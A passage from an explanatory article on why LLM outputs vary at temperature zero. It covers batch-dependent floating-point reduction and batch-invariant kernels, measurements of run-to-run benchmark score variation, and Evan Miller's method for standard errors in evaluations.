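4. The change carries through the remaining layers to the logits. If the top two logits are nearly tied, it can reverse their order.
5. Greedy decoding then takes the other token, and the texts diverge.

One kernel that Bao and colleagues examined illustrates the second step. For long texts, its code divides 528 by eight times the batch size and rounds up to get the number of pieces to cut each sum into. A batch of 8 requests gives nine pieces, a batch of 33 gives two and a batch of 66 leaves the sum whole. The code cuts up the sums for speed, because a small batch would otherwise leave most of the cores idle. Bao and colleagues were studying kernels that AI agents had written, and confirmed that 19 of the 83 to which the test applied were not batch-invariant.

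Gond and colleagues explain that the content of other requests in the batch, including those from other users, has no direct effect on a token's result. For most kernels, only the size of the batch matters, and the request's position in it makes no difference.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the first three steps directly. They ran the same prompts alone and in batches of different sizes and orders, on one GPU, and compared all the next-token logits. With the default settings of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, 177 of 296 pairs matched bit for bit on Llama 3.1 8B, and 70 of 296 matched on Gemma 3 4B.

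For the last two steps, Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time and kept the answers as a reference. They then sent the same requests at a rate of six per second, so that the server batched them. Each answer was 512 tokens long. The two versions usually agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed to the end. Most of those that split had almost no run of matching tokens afterward. Reversals are therefore rare per token, but a single one is usually enough to change the rest of the answer.

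### Three operations and how to make them batch-invariant

Most operations in a model process each number separately, so the batch size doesn't affect their results. Thinking Machines replaced the kernels for the three operations that add up lists of numbers.

The simplest is RMSNorm, which rescales the numbers that represent a token so that their typical size stays constant from layer to layer:

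$$y_i = w_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j^2}}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the token's numbers, usually several thousand of them, and the weights $w_i$ come from training. The order of addition matters in the sum of squares. With a large batch, each core takes a whole token and adds up its squares from beginning to end. With fewer tokens than cores, a fast kernel splits one token's squares among several cores, which changes the order. Keeping each token on one core at every batch size fixes this. Some cores will sometimes be idle, but a small batch runs quickly anyway. Splitting every sum in the same way at every batch size also works, and keeps more cores busy on small batches, but is less efficient on large ones.

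Matrix multiplication takes most of the computing time. The kernel cuts the output into tiles and gives each tile to a core, which computes all the sums in it. A result of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, cut into tiles of 128 by 128, makes 64 tiles and so uses only 64 cores, fewer than a modern GPU has. To use the rest, fast kernels divide each sum among several cores, a technique called split-K. For small batches, they may also switch to a different hardware instruction, which can add numbers in a different order. The fix is to use one tile size and one instruction for every batch.

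Estimates of the resulting slowdown vary widely. Thinking Machines' kernels were about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library. Gond and colleagues timed the same kernels on a matrix from Llama 3.1 8B and measured a peak of 194 trillion operations per second, against 527 trillion for the standard library, a loss of 63%. Both figures are for kernels that had received little optimisation. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that its own kernels match or beat split-K in most major cases.

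Attention, which lets the model draw on earlier text when it computes the next token, is the hardest of the three. For each earlier token, the server stores numbers called keys and values in the KV cache. To produce the next token, the kernel computes a weighted sum over all of them, so the sum has more terms as the text gets longer. While the model is writing, each request has only one new token at a time, which leaves little work to divide except the sum itself. Computing that sum without splitting it, as with RMSNorm, could make long texts very slow.

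The usual method is to decide how many pieces the cores need and cut the stored text evenly, so 1,000 tokens cut into four pieces gives 250 tokens each. Even if the number of pieces is always four, the boundaries can move, because a server sometimes processes several tokens of one text together. If it handles token 1,000 along with the 200 tokens after it, each piece is 300 tokens long, and the first boundary moves from token 250 to token 300. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number. With pieces of 256 tokens, a text of 1,000 tokens makes three full pieces and one of 232. A longer text only adds to the end, so the earlier boundaries stay where they were.

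A similar problem occurs where stored text meets new text. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens already in the store and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones, whereas all 128 together would fill four. The additions are grouped differently in each case, so the result depends on how much of the text the server had already processed. Thinking Machines solved this by writing the new keys and values into the store before attention begins, which gives the kernel one continuous list however much text was stored beforehand.

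*DeepSeek-V4* describes a different approach that uses two attention kernels. One keeps a whole text on one core, and the other spreads it over several but is designed to add in exactly the same order as the first. The paper describes the remaining overhead as negligible.

### One text instead of 80

With the new kernels in place, Thinking Machines repeated the Feynman test, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

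This result is strong evidence that the kernels caused the variation. By itself it would not rule out the race between threads, because kernels with a fixed order of addition would remove that too. Three findings together support batch size as the cause: repeated multiplications agree exactly when the batch stays the same, the forward pass contains no atomic adds, and the logits change when only the batch changes.

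Identical text is also a weaker standard than identical logits, because small numerical differences change the text only when they reverse a near tie between tokens. When Qin and colleagues compared logits, vLLM's own batch-invariant mode produced matches on every pair for Llama 3.1 8B but not for Gemma 3 4B, so success on one model does not guarantee success on another.

Thinking Machines measured the slowdown in a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU. The server produced 1,000 texts of 90 to 110 tokens each.

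| Configuration | Time |
|---|---|
| vLLM with default settings | 26 seconds |
| Batch-invariant kernels, first version | 55 seconds |
| Batch-invariant kernels with a better attention kernel | 42 seconds |

The better version still took about 60% longer than the default. That is a minor slowdown for a laboratory that runs its own evaluations. But a company that serves millions of customers would need far more hardware to handle the same traffic, and most of those customers don't need repeatable text.

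Making one answer repeatable also slows every other request in the batch. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests on SGLang, another open-source serving program, and only one needed a repeatable answer. All eleven had to go through the slower kernels, and total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. They propose a faster method in which the server writes tokens with its usual fast kernels, then recomputes them in groups of fixed size, where the order of addition is always the same. If a recomputed token differs, the server discards everything after that point and continues from the corrected text. The server checks only the requests that ask for repeatability, and output in the same test stayed at 911 tokens per second. A provider could offer this as an option on individual requests, so expense is a weaker excuse for leaving it out than it was in 2025.

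### The earlier theory about experts

In 2023, before the Thinking Machines experiment, the pseudonymous blogger 152334H offered a rival explanation, arguing that GPT-4's answers varied at temperature zero because of its architecture. OpenAI had not published the design, but many people believed GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token to only a few of its experts.

The theory relied on an observation in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023). In many mixture-of-experts models, each expert can accept only a limited number of tokens from a group. If the group contains tokens from several requests and too many of them suit the same expert, some have to go to another expert or to none. A token's path through the model then depends on the other requests in the group, so the same text can produce different outputs in different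 batches even though the model is deterministic for each batch as a whole.

This mechanism is separate from rounding and could change the output much more. When a token's expert is full, the token goes through different weights, whereas rounding changes only the last digits of the computed values. Batch-invariant kernels would not fix this, because an expert can still fill up even when the arithmetic is exact.

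The Feynman test bears on the theory because Qwen3-235B is itself a mixture-of-experts model, using about 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token. If competition for places had affected its answers, replacing the kernels should have left some variation, but none remained. The theory also does not explain why the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, which has no experts, vary with the batch.

So answers can vary without expert routing, and in at least one large model routing added no visible variation to the text. It could still contribute in GPT-4's case if the serving software limits how many tokens each expert can take, which OpenAI has not disclosed. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking whether a provider ran the model it claims, lists expert capacity as another way other requests can affect a result. Routing could also amplify rounding differences. If two experts score almost equally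 for a token, a change in the last digit can change which one receives the token, much as it can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks.

### How far the explanation reaches closed servers

Thinking Machines concludes that changing server load is the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying answers. Its experiment used an open-weight model on a server whose software the company could change. Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can replace the kernels on those companies' servers to see whether the variation disappears, so for closed models the conclusion is an inference.

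It is a good inference that batching makes the answers differ, because commercial providers have strong reasons to batch requests and the result of floating-point addition depends on order on any chip, including Google's own processors. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* recorded shifting log probabilities for GPT-4.1, as batch effects would produce.

Other causes would produce the same differences. Successive requests to a large provider may reach different types of GPU, or machines with different software versions, and a batch-invariant kernel gives identical results only when hardware and software stay the same. Very large models run on several GPUs that add their partial results together, and Gond and colleagues point out that one common method of doing this changes the order of addition with a token's position in the batch. The number format matters too. Zhang, Rando and colleagues,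 in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, inferred from API responses that GPT-4 used 32-bit logits and GPT-4.1 used the coarser bfloat16. An outsider who sees two different answers can't tell which of these causes was responsible.

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, measured the combined effect without trying to separate the causes. They sent each question to a closed model 100 times at temperature zero, limited the answers to 32 tokens and recorded what share of the answers were identical. They then ran two small open-weight models at a range of temperatures to find the one that produced a similar amount of variation. This "background temperature" averaged 0.075 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, 0.065 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.015 for xAI's Grok 3 mini. These figures are rough, because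 the result depends on the reference model. For GPT-4.1 nano, one gave 0.05 and the other 0.10.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, accessed through Amazon's servers, gave the same answer all 100 times to each of 30 questions. But the answers stopped at 32 tokens, so this result doesn't establish that the servers used batch-invariant kernels. In the Feynman test, Qwen3-235B's answers with ordinary kernels first differed at token 103, so they would also have been identical if cut off at 32 tokens.

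Longer answers would have settled that question for Claude Sonnet 4. Nobody outside the providers can run the test on the strongest closed models of late 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, because they do not accept a temperature of zero. At their fixed sampling settings, 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would almost all differ from one another, whether or not the kernels were batch-invariant.

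## Ten runs of the same tests on hosted models: how far scores move

Benchmarks grade answers, and a model can word the same answer differently from one run to the next. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) were the first to systematically measure how often hosted models' wording changes between runs, how often their answers change, and how much scores move as a result. They published the study at the Eval4NLP workshop in December 2025 as *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, with the same headline figures.

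### Five models and eight tasks

Atil and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. The Llama and Mixtral models are open-weight, but the researchers used all five models through APIs whose servers they did not control. Every request used temperature 0, top-p 1 and a fixed seed. When they ran the smaller Llama on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, the results were the same every time, which fits the batching explanation.

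The eight tasks came from two standard collections of multiple-choice questions, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, and had 100 to 282 questions each. Each model answered each task's questions ten times with only the question in the prompt (zero-shot) and ten times with three or five solved examples before the question (few-shot). The prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

The study introduced two measures of agreement. TARr@10, the total agreement rate for raw text, is the share of questions for which all ten responses match character for character. TARa@10 is the share for which a program extracts the same answer from all ten, so "The answer is a)" agrees with "a) is the answer". Neither measure depends on whether the answer is right. Both are strict, because one differing response in ten breaks agreement. If each response to a question had a 5% chance of departing from the usual answer,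 all ten would match only about 60% of the time.

These are the few-shot results for GPT-4o:

| Task | Questions | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 250 | 36.8% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Navigation | 250 | 46.0% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Humorous edits of film and band names | 250 | 0% | 95.2% | 90.8% |
| Public relations | 110 | 37.3% | 92.7% | 76.4% |
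| European history | 165 | 9.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Professional accounting | 282 | 4.6% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| Geometric shapes | 250 | 0% | 63.2% | 68.4% |
| College mathematics | 100 | 0% | 50.0% | 69.0% |

GPT-4o did not produce identical text in all ten runs for any of the 250 questions about film and band names, but it chose the same option every time for 238 of them. On college mathematics, its answer changed at least once for half the questions.

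Atil and colleagues measured how far scores moved by subtracting each model's lowest score in ten runs from its highest. The difference was between 5% and 15% on some tasks. On a 100-question test, 15% is 15 questions, which is more than enough to change the order of models on a leaderboard.

High agreement between runs does not mean that a model is accurate. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer in all ten runs for 91.6% of the geometric-shapes questions, but its median accuracy was 15.2%. Adding worked examples raised its accuracy to 59.6% and lowered its agreement to 62.8%.

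Atil and colleagues also ran GPT-4o and the larger Llama 20 times on college mathematics. They concluded that the scores were not normally distributed, so they reported medians and ranges instead of standard deviations. Their test gave a p-value below one in a billion, which is surprisingly extreme for 20 scores, so the shape of the distribution is less certain than the p-value implies.

### The gap of 70% between best and worst

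Atil and colleagues report a gap of up to 70% between "best possible" and "worst possible" accuracy. No run scored at either end of that gap. For the best possible accuracy, they counted a question as right if any of the ten runs got it right, and for the worst, they counted it as wrong if any run got it wrong.

Suppose a test has two questions. The first run gets only question 1 right, and the second run gets only question 2 right. Both runs score 50%, but the best possible accuracy is 100% and the worst possible is 0%.

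The gap between the best and worst possible accuracy can be large even when scores are steady. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly will score about 90% in every run of a long test. After ten runs, it will have answered almost every question correctly at least once, so its best possible accuracy is close to 100%. But it will have answered only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the questions correctly all ten times, which is its worst possible accuracy. More runs widen the gap, although they make the average more certain.

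The largest gap between best and worst scores was 72 points, for Mixtral on college mathematics with examples in the prompt. Mixtral got 75 of the 100 questions right in at least one run (the best score) but only 3 right in all ten (the worst score), so it got 72 questions right in some runs and wrong in others. Its median accuracy was 31.5%. The 2024 version of the study mistakenly discusses the gap as if it were the difference between Mixtral's highest and lowest runs.

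The gap is useful because it counts the questions a model gets right in some runs and wrong in others. GPT-4o's figures on the same test were 88% and 44%, so there were 44 such questions. Its answer varied on 50, so on the other six it only switched between wrong answers. This matters to someone who relies on a single answer to a single question. For reproducing a score, the relevant figure is the gap between whole runs, which was up to 15%.

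### Newer measurements at temperature zero

*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) measured how much the text of responses varied between runs, without grading it. Nicholson sent everyday requests, such as one for advice on starting a vegetable garden, 20 or 30 times each to GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's API and to Llama 3.1 8B on a local GPU. The main measure was the number of distinct texts divided by the number of runs. At temperature 0, this averaged 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama.

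GPT-4o mini's score of 0.24 corresponds to about seven distinct texts in 30 runs. Thirty identical answers would score 0.03. Nicholson takes 0.24 to mean that the model gives a different output about a quarter of the time, but the measure doesn't show how often each text appeared. There could be one text that appeared 24 times and six that appeared once each, or seven that each appeared about four times. The texts were also similar, with two GPT-4o mini answers to the same prompt sharing on average 89% of their combined vocabulary.

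The local result is harder to interpret. Llama processed one request at a time, so batching with other requests cannot explain why it scored above the minimum. Nicholson also describes the model as Llama 3.1 in one place and Llama 3 in another.

Scores on graded tests are steadier. In *MemCode*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated an evaluation of their memory system for AI agents six times, with GPT-4o mini at temperature 0. The benchmark, LoCoMo, has 1,540 questions about long conversations. The number of correct answers ranged from 1,199 to 1,212, or 77.86% to 78.70%, a spread of 0.84 points. This spread includes variation from every stage that used a language model: storing facts from the conversation, answering the questions and judging the answers.

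Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similarly stable through Amazon's Bedrock service. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) had the model remove names, dates and other identifying details from hospital notes. They measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of identifying details removed with the share of removals that were correct. Sonnet scored between 0.905 and 0.910 in five trials at temperature 0 on ten notes with 1,758 identifying details.

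Results varied more when Palacios and colleagues added a second model call. In one such set-up, Sonnet removed the details and Claude Opus 4.8 then restored anything it judged harmless. Scores in the five trials ranged from 0.890 to 0.942, and unnecessary removals from 116 to 327. They attribute this partly to Opus 4.8, which does not accept a temperature setting. However, when Sonnet made both passes at temperature 0 in a test on 100 notes, the standard deviation over three runs was 0.043, more than twice that of the set-up with Opus. The second pass therefore seems to matter more than the missing temperature setting.

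Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, tested whether temperature 0 changes the average score on their benchmark, which covers grammar and translation in 30 languages. Using about 600 items in six of those languages, they compared one run at temperature 0 with the mean of three runs at the default temperature for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.6 Max. They called the two settings equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within five points of zero on a 100-point scale.

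Four of the five models passed the equivalence test on grammar, and four passed on translation. GPT-5.4's scores differed by 0.1 points on grammar and 0.3 on translation. DeepSeek failed on grammar, scoring 3.4 points lower at its default, and Qwen failed on translation, scoring 4.0 points lower. Grok passed on translation even though it scored 3.3 points lower at its default, with an interval of 2.0 to 4.6 points that excludes zero. "Equivalent" in this study therefore means that any difference is probably smaller than five points, which is a wide margin for ranking models.

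Temperature 0 did not make GPT-5.4 repeatable either. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested the model at five temperatures on checking the quality of written requirements, and found that scores still varied between runs at the lower settings. Median accuracy was 0.64 at temperature 0 and 0.66 at temperature 1.

### Why the text changes more than the score

Many differences are only in the wording. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, reports that DeepSeek R1, given the same reasoning problem twice, reached the same correct value both times through differently worded derivations. A grader that checks the final value gives both replies full marks.

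Some changed answers go from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, so their effects on the score partly cancel out. In the third of the six LoCoMo runs, GPT-4o mini had its worst result on questions that combine several facts, about five correct answers below its average, but its best result on questions that need only one fact, about six above average. Its overall score stayed within a third of a point of the mean. The same happens in agent tests. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that between 18% and 46% of 50 repeated tasks changed result, depending on the model, while the average score rose by at most 0.03.

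Scores on longer tests move less between runs because a larger share of the changes in individual answers cancel out. Suppose that 10% of a test's questions change between right and wrong from one run to the next, and that each change is equally likely to go either way. On a test of 1,540 questions, 154 answers change, and the typical net effect is about the square root of that number, or 12 questions, which is 0.8 points. On a test of 100 questions, ten answers change, and the typical net effect is about three questions, or 3 points, which is almost four times as large.

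The changes cancel out only if they are independent. If a provider updates the model, or a parser stops recognising a common answer format, many answers can change in the same direction, and using a longer test won't keep the score from shifting.

### When the score does move

One LoCoMo category, called Open, has only 96 questions. Its score ranged from 43.75% to 50% over the same six runs in which the overall score moved by 0.84 points. The 6.25-point range amounts to six questions. Comparisons of models by category rely on these smaller, noisier tests, even if the benchmark as a whole is large.

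A single run of a short test can also exaggerate a lead. *GateTruth*, a chip-design benchmark, has 60 tasks in its main track. In the published single run, Anthropic's Opus model scored 46.99 and its Sonnet model 42.09. *GateTruth* (2026) reports that two more runs brought the three-run averages to 46.18 and 45.01, which cut the lead from almost five points to just over one. The extra runs, which covered three Anthropic models, cost $5.63 in total.

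Even a stable score may vary too much for the comparison an evaluator wants to make. Li and colleagues tested eleven alternative settings for their memory system against the default. Nine scored within 0.84 points of the default, which is the spread they found between identical runs. All eleven scored below the default, which suggests that it is slightly better than most of them, but one run of each is not enough to show that it beats any particular one.

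Repeatability also depends heavily on how many questions are borderline for the model. A question that the model gets right half the time will have the same result in two runs only 50% of the time, compared with 98% for a question it gets right 99% of the time. Benchmarks that still separate the best models are likely to contain many borderline questions, so their results may be the least repeatable.

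Repeatability also depends on whether the evaluator uses an API or a chatbot website. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, ran nine benchmarks five times on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and calculated how often two runs gave the same result, right or wrong, on a question. Agreement was 2.1 percentage points higher on average through the APIs than through the matching chatbot websites, so an API figure may slightly overstate the chatbot's repeatability.

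Some models are also more repeatable than others on identical tasks. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) describes an experiment in which models predicted how 340 people would answer two survey questions, ten times for each person. Reliability was measured as roughly the share of variation in the predictions that came from differences between people rather than between repeats. It was 0.97 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 0.60 to 0.77 for GPT-5.4 mini. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that one model's repeatability figure applies to another.

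If a parser is fragile, a score can change when only the wording of an answer has changed. If a script looks for "Answer: B" and the model writes "B is correct", the script may record no answer. Atil and colleagues warn that their own extraction program relied on many hard-coded rules. One of their zero-shot results looks wrong. They report that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave identical text for 97.2% of the film and band names but identical parsed answers for only 95.6%. The same text should always produce the same parsed answer, so either the parser or the table contains an error.

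Failing to submit a final answer can have the same effect. In a 25-item test of extracting facts from technical datasheets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 passed every item in every repeat, while the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B passed 23, 19 and 15. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that Qwen stopped without submitting an answer on a different set of items in each run. The perfect scores are only weak evidence that the other two models are stable, because a test that a model passes completely cannot reveal small variations in its ability.

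Atil and colleagues also found that models with longer outputs on a task were less consistent across runs, both in wording and in the final answer. They suggest limiting output length to make models more stable, but this is poor advice for evaluating a reasoning model, because a tight limit can cut off the reasoning or the answer. The correlation also doesn't prove that length causes the variation, since difficult questions tend to produce both longer answers and more uncertain ones. Burkert and colleagues nevertheless expect the largest variation in reasoning models.

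### Models that do not accept temperature zero

Much of this evidence comes from old models. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 and GPT-4o mini in 2024, and neither writes a long hidden chain of reasoning before answering. Evaluators can't repeat these experiments at temperature 0 on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

Published tables do not always make clear which temperature setting a model actually used. When a reasoning model rejects temperature 0, Burkert and colleagues leave the setting out of the request but still list the result under temperature 0, marked with an asterisk. A reader who misses the asterisk will mistake a sampled result for a greedy one. DeepSeek R1 is easier to mislabel because it accepts the setting but does not apply it. *Wrong and More Confident* sent temperature 0 with every request and had to check which models applied it.

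For the newest models, the practical measurement is therefore how far scores move at the provider's own settings. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) tests how well a model can play a particular person in surveys, chats, websites and apps, with 502 to 707 tasks in each setting. It ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna three times and reports that two runs of the same model differed by 1.1 to 2.3 points on average and by 4.7 at most. These differences include variation from sampling by the simulated conversation partner and the judge.

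Sol led Luna in all twelve comparisons, by 8.9 to 20.8 points depending on the setting. One run would have been enough to show which model was better, but not to measure either score to within a point. If the models had been only two points apart, a single run could easily have put them in the wrong order.

Open-ended work is much less repeatable. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) had models read customer comments and list the main themes, up to ten times per question. It measured "theme churn", roughly the proportion of themes that changed from one run to the next. Churn averaged 0.616 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.706 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5's churn rose from 0.552 with 100 comments to 0.726 with 5,000, but the larger test produced only nine usable runs, and its confidence interval is 0.197 to 1.

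Churn doesn't measure mistakes, because two different lists can both describe the comments fairly. A multiple-choice test reduces thousands of possible texts to four or five letters, which hides most of the variation in how the model reached its answer. A list of themes isn't reduced this way, so a model with a steady benchmark score can still give a company a substantially different report each time the company repeats the same analysis.

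## Asking each question several times: Evan Miller's method for error bars

A model's test score depends partly on luck, both in how the model answers on a given run and in which questions the test contains. Rerunning the test measures only the first kind of luck, because every rerun uses the same questions. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), written at Anthropic, gives formulas that cover both. Later work on evaluation statistics builds on the paper or criticizes it.

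Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. He aims to estimate the model's average score over the whole pool, which he takes to be the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

### Deriving the standard error

Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of answering question $i$ correctly. An answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so the score has mean $p_i$ and variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. This within-question variance peaks at 0.25 when the model is right half the time, and is zero when the model is always right or always wrong. If the evaluator asks the question $K$ times and the answers are independent, averaging their scores divides the variance by $K$.

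Some questions are harder than others, so $p$ also varies from question to question. Its variance, $\mathrm{Var}(p)$, is the between-question variance. For a question drawn at random from the pool, the two variances add up. Averaging over $N$ independently drawn questions then divides the total by $N$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]}{K}\right]$$

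Here $\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]$ is the within-question variance averaged over the pool. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression, and the usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Adding questions shrinks both terms, but adding repeats shrinks only the second.

Two tests with the same average score can have very different proportions of the two variances. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a February 2026 report by the US standards agency, describes two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables, and the other asks whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent across repeats of a table question than across repeats of a logic question, but their success varied more from one table question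 to another. Repeating questions would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more than that of the table score.

### A test of 200 questions

Suppose a model takes a test with 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. Its chance $p$ of answering correctly is 0.9 on each easy question and 0.3 on each hard one, so its true mean score is 0.6. Every $p$ is 0.3 away from that mean, so the between-question variance is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. The within-question variance is 0.09 for an easy question and 0.21 for a hard one, or 0.15 on average.

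| Answers per question | Spread if the same questions are rerun | Full standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.1 |

The spread of scores across reruns leaves out the between-question variance, because every rerun uses the same questions. This spread is $\sqrt{0.15/(200K)}$, which approaches zero as $K$, the number of times each question is asked, grows. The full standard error also includes the variation from drawing these 200 questions instead of another 200, so it never falls below 2.1 points.

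Whether to use the rerun spread or the full standard error depends on the claim. A second laboratory that tries to reproduce the score on the same questions should use the rerun spread. Both laboratories' scores vary between runs, so the typical gap between two single runs is $\sqrt{2} \times 2.7$, or 3.9 points, and a gap of up to 7.6 points is consistent with chance at the 95% level. If both laboratories collect four answers per question, that limit falls to 3.8 points. A claim about how good the model is at this kind of question needs the full standard error.

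NIST calls the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and warns that two models can differ significantly on the first but not the second. Sida Wang, a researcher at Meta, takes a stricter view in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), criticising the makers of Terminal-Bench, a test of agents, for basing confidence intervals on reruns alone. Wang argues that reruns are enough only when the particular questions matter in themselves, as with a driving test whose questions are public. That is right for claims about ability, but the particular questions also matter when checking whether a published score can be reproduced.

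Treating four answers to each of 200 questions as 800 independent answers is a common mistake. It gives a standard error of 1.7 points, which is too large for a rerun on the same questions (1.4) and too small for new questions (2.5). Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this mistake on real data in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* They ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. For the typical model, the interval calculated from pooled answers was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs of models on their leaderboard were too close to separate.

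To calculate the full standard error correctly, the evaluator averages the scores of the $K$ answers to each question, takes the standard deviation of those 200 averages and divides it by $\sqrt{200}$. Estimating the rerun spread requires at least two runs. With exactly two, the within-question variance is half the share of questions whose result changed. In the example, about 60 of the 200 questions (30%) would change between right and wrong, which gives a variance of 0.15.

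Many evaluators instead take the standard deviation of the total scores from a few runs. Wang shows that this wastes most of the data. In a simulation with 100 coin-flip questions and five runs, the variance estimate from the five totals was about 500 times as variable as the estimate made question by question. Coin-flip questions favor the question-by-question method, but its advantage is still large on easier questions.

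### Why lowering the temperature does not help

Setting the temperature to zero, where the API still allows it, removes almost all the within-question variance, but it can change the score and raise the between-question variance. Suppose greedy decoding turns every 0.9 in the example into 1 and every 0.3 into 0. Every rerun then gives the same score, apart from small differences in serving, but that score is 50% instead of 60%, and the between-question variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25. The full standard error is 3.5 points, the same as for a single sampled run, and repeats can no longer reduce it. Sampling four answers per question would have reduced it to 2.5 points.

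The figures match at 3.5 points because, with one answer per question, the two variances always add up to $m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the mean score. This sum is 0.24 at a mean of 60% and 0.25 at 50%. Lowering the temperature moves variance from the term that repeated sampling can reduce to the term that it can't.

Miller makes this argument under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!", using the example of true/false questions that the model answers in a single token. At temperature 1, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, which gives a between-question variance of 1/12. At temperature 0, that chance becomes 1 if it was above one half and 0 if it was below, so the variance triples to 1/4.

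In that case the mean stays at one half. In Miller's other example, the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Greedy decoding then raises the mean from 2/3 to 3/4 and the between-question variance from 1/27 to 3/16, about five times as much. (The paper misprints the new success rate as 1/4, but its results use 3/4.)

Wang found the predicted shift in real data. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise was within questions at temperature 0.8 and between questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

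The change in the mean is probably smaller in practice than in these examples. The examples assume that greedy decoding always gives the model's more likely answer, which is true when the answer is one token. After thousands of tokens of reasoning, greedy decoding can end in an answer that sampling would rarely produce. Burkert and colleagues found that temperature 0 and the default temperature gave similar averages for most models.

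Miller's warning about low temperatures also concerns the full standard error. A low temperature does help someone who only wants to get the same score again on the same questions, and Miller accepts it when the aim is to study the model at that temperature.

Miller recommends one way to remove within-question variance. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the evaluator can use the probability of the correct letter as the score, which is as precise as asking the question infinitely many times. This requires an API that returns probabilities and a model that answers without reasoning first. GPT-6 Astra meets neither condition, so its evaluators have to repeat the questions.

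### Questions that come in groups

The formula assumes that each question is drawn independently, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. A model that can't solve a problem in English will probably fail in French too, so the 2,500 questions contain less information than 2,500 separate problems would.

Miller borrows a correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error. With $d_i$ as the score on question $i$ minus the overall mean score, it is:

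$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_i\, d_j}$$

The sum includes each pair of questions within a group once. A pair adds to the error when both scores are above average or both are below it. If scores within a group are unrelated, the products tend to cancel and the correction disappears, but if they always agree, each group counts as a single question.

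Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic's models on MGSM and on two tests of reading comprehension, DROP and RACE-H, where several questions share a passage:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Standard error, ignoring groups | Standard error, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 points | 1.34 points |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

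DROP's questions are grouped by passage, and an evaluator who ignored this grouping would report a confidence interval a third as wide as it should be. Repeated answers to one question also form a group, so pooling all the answers as if they were independent would make the interval too narrow.

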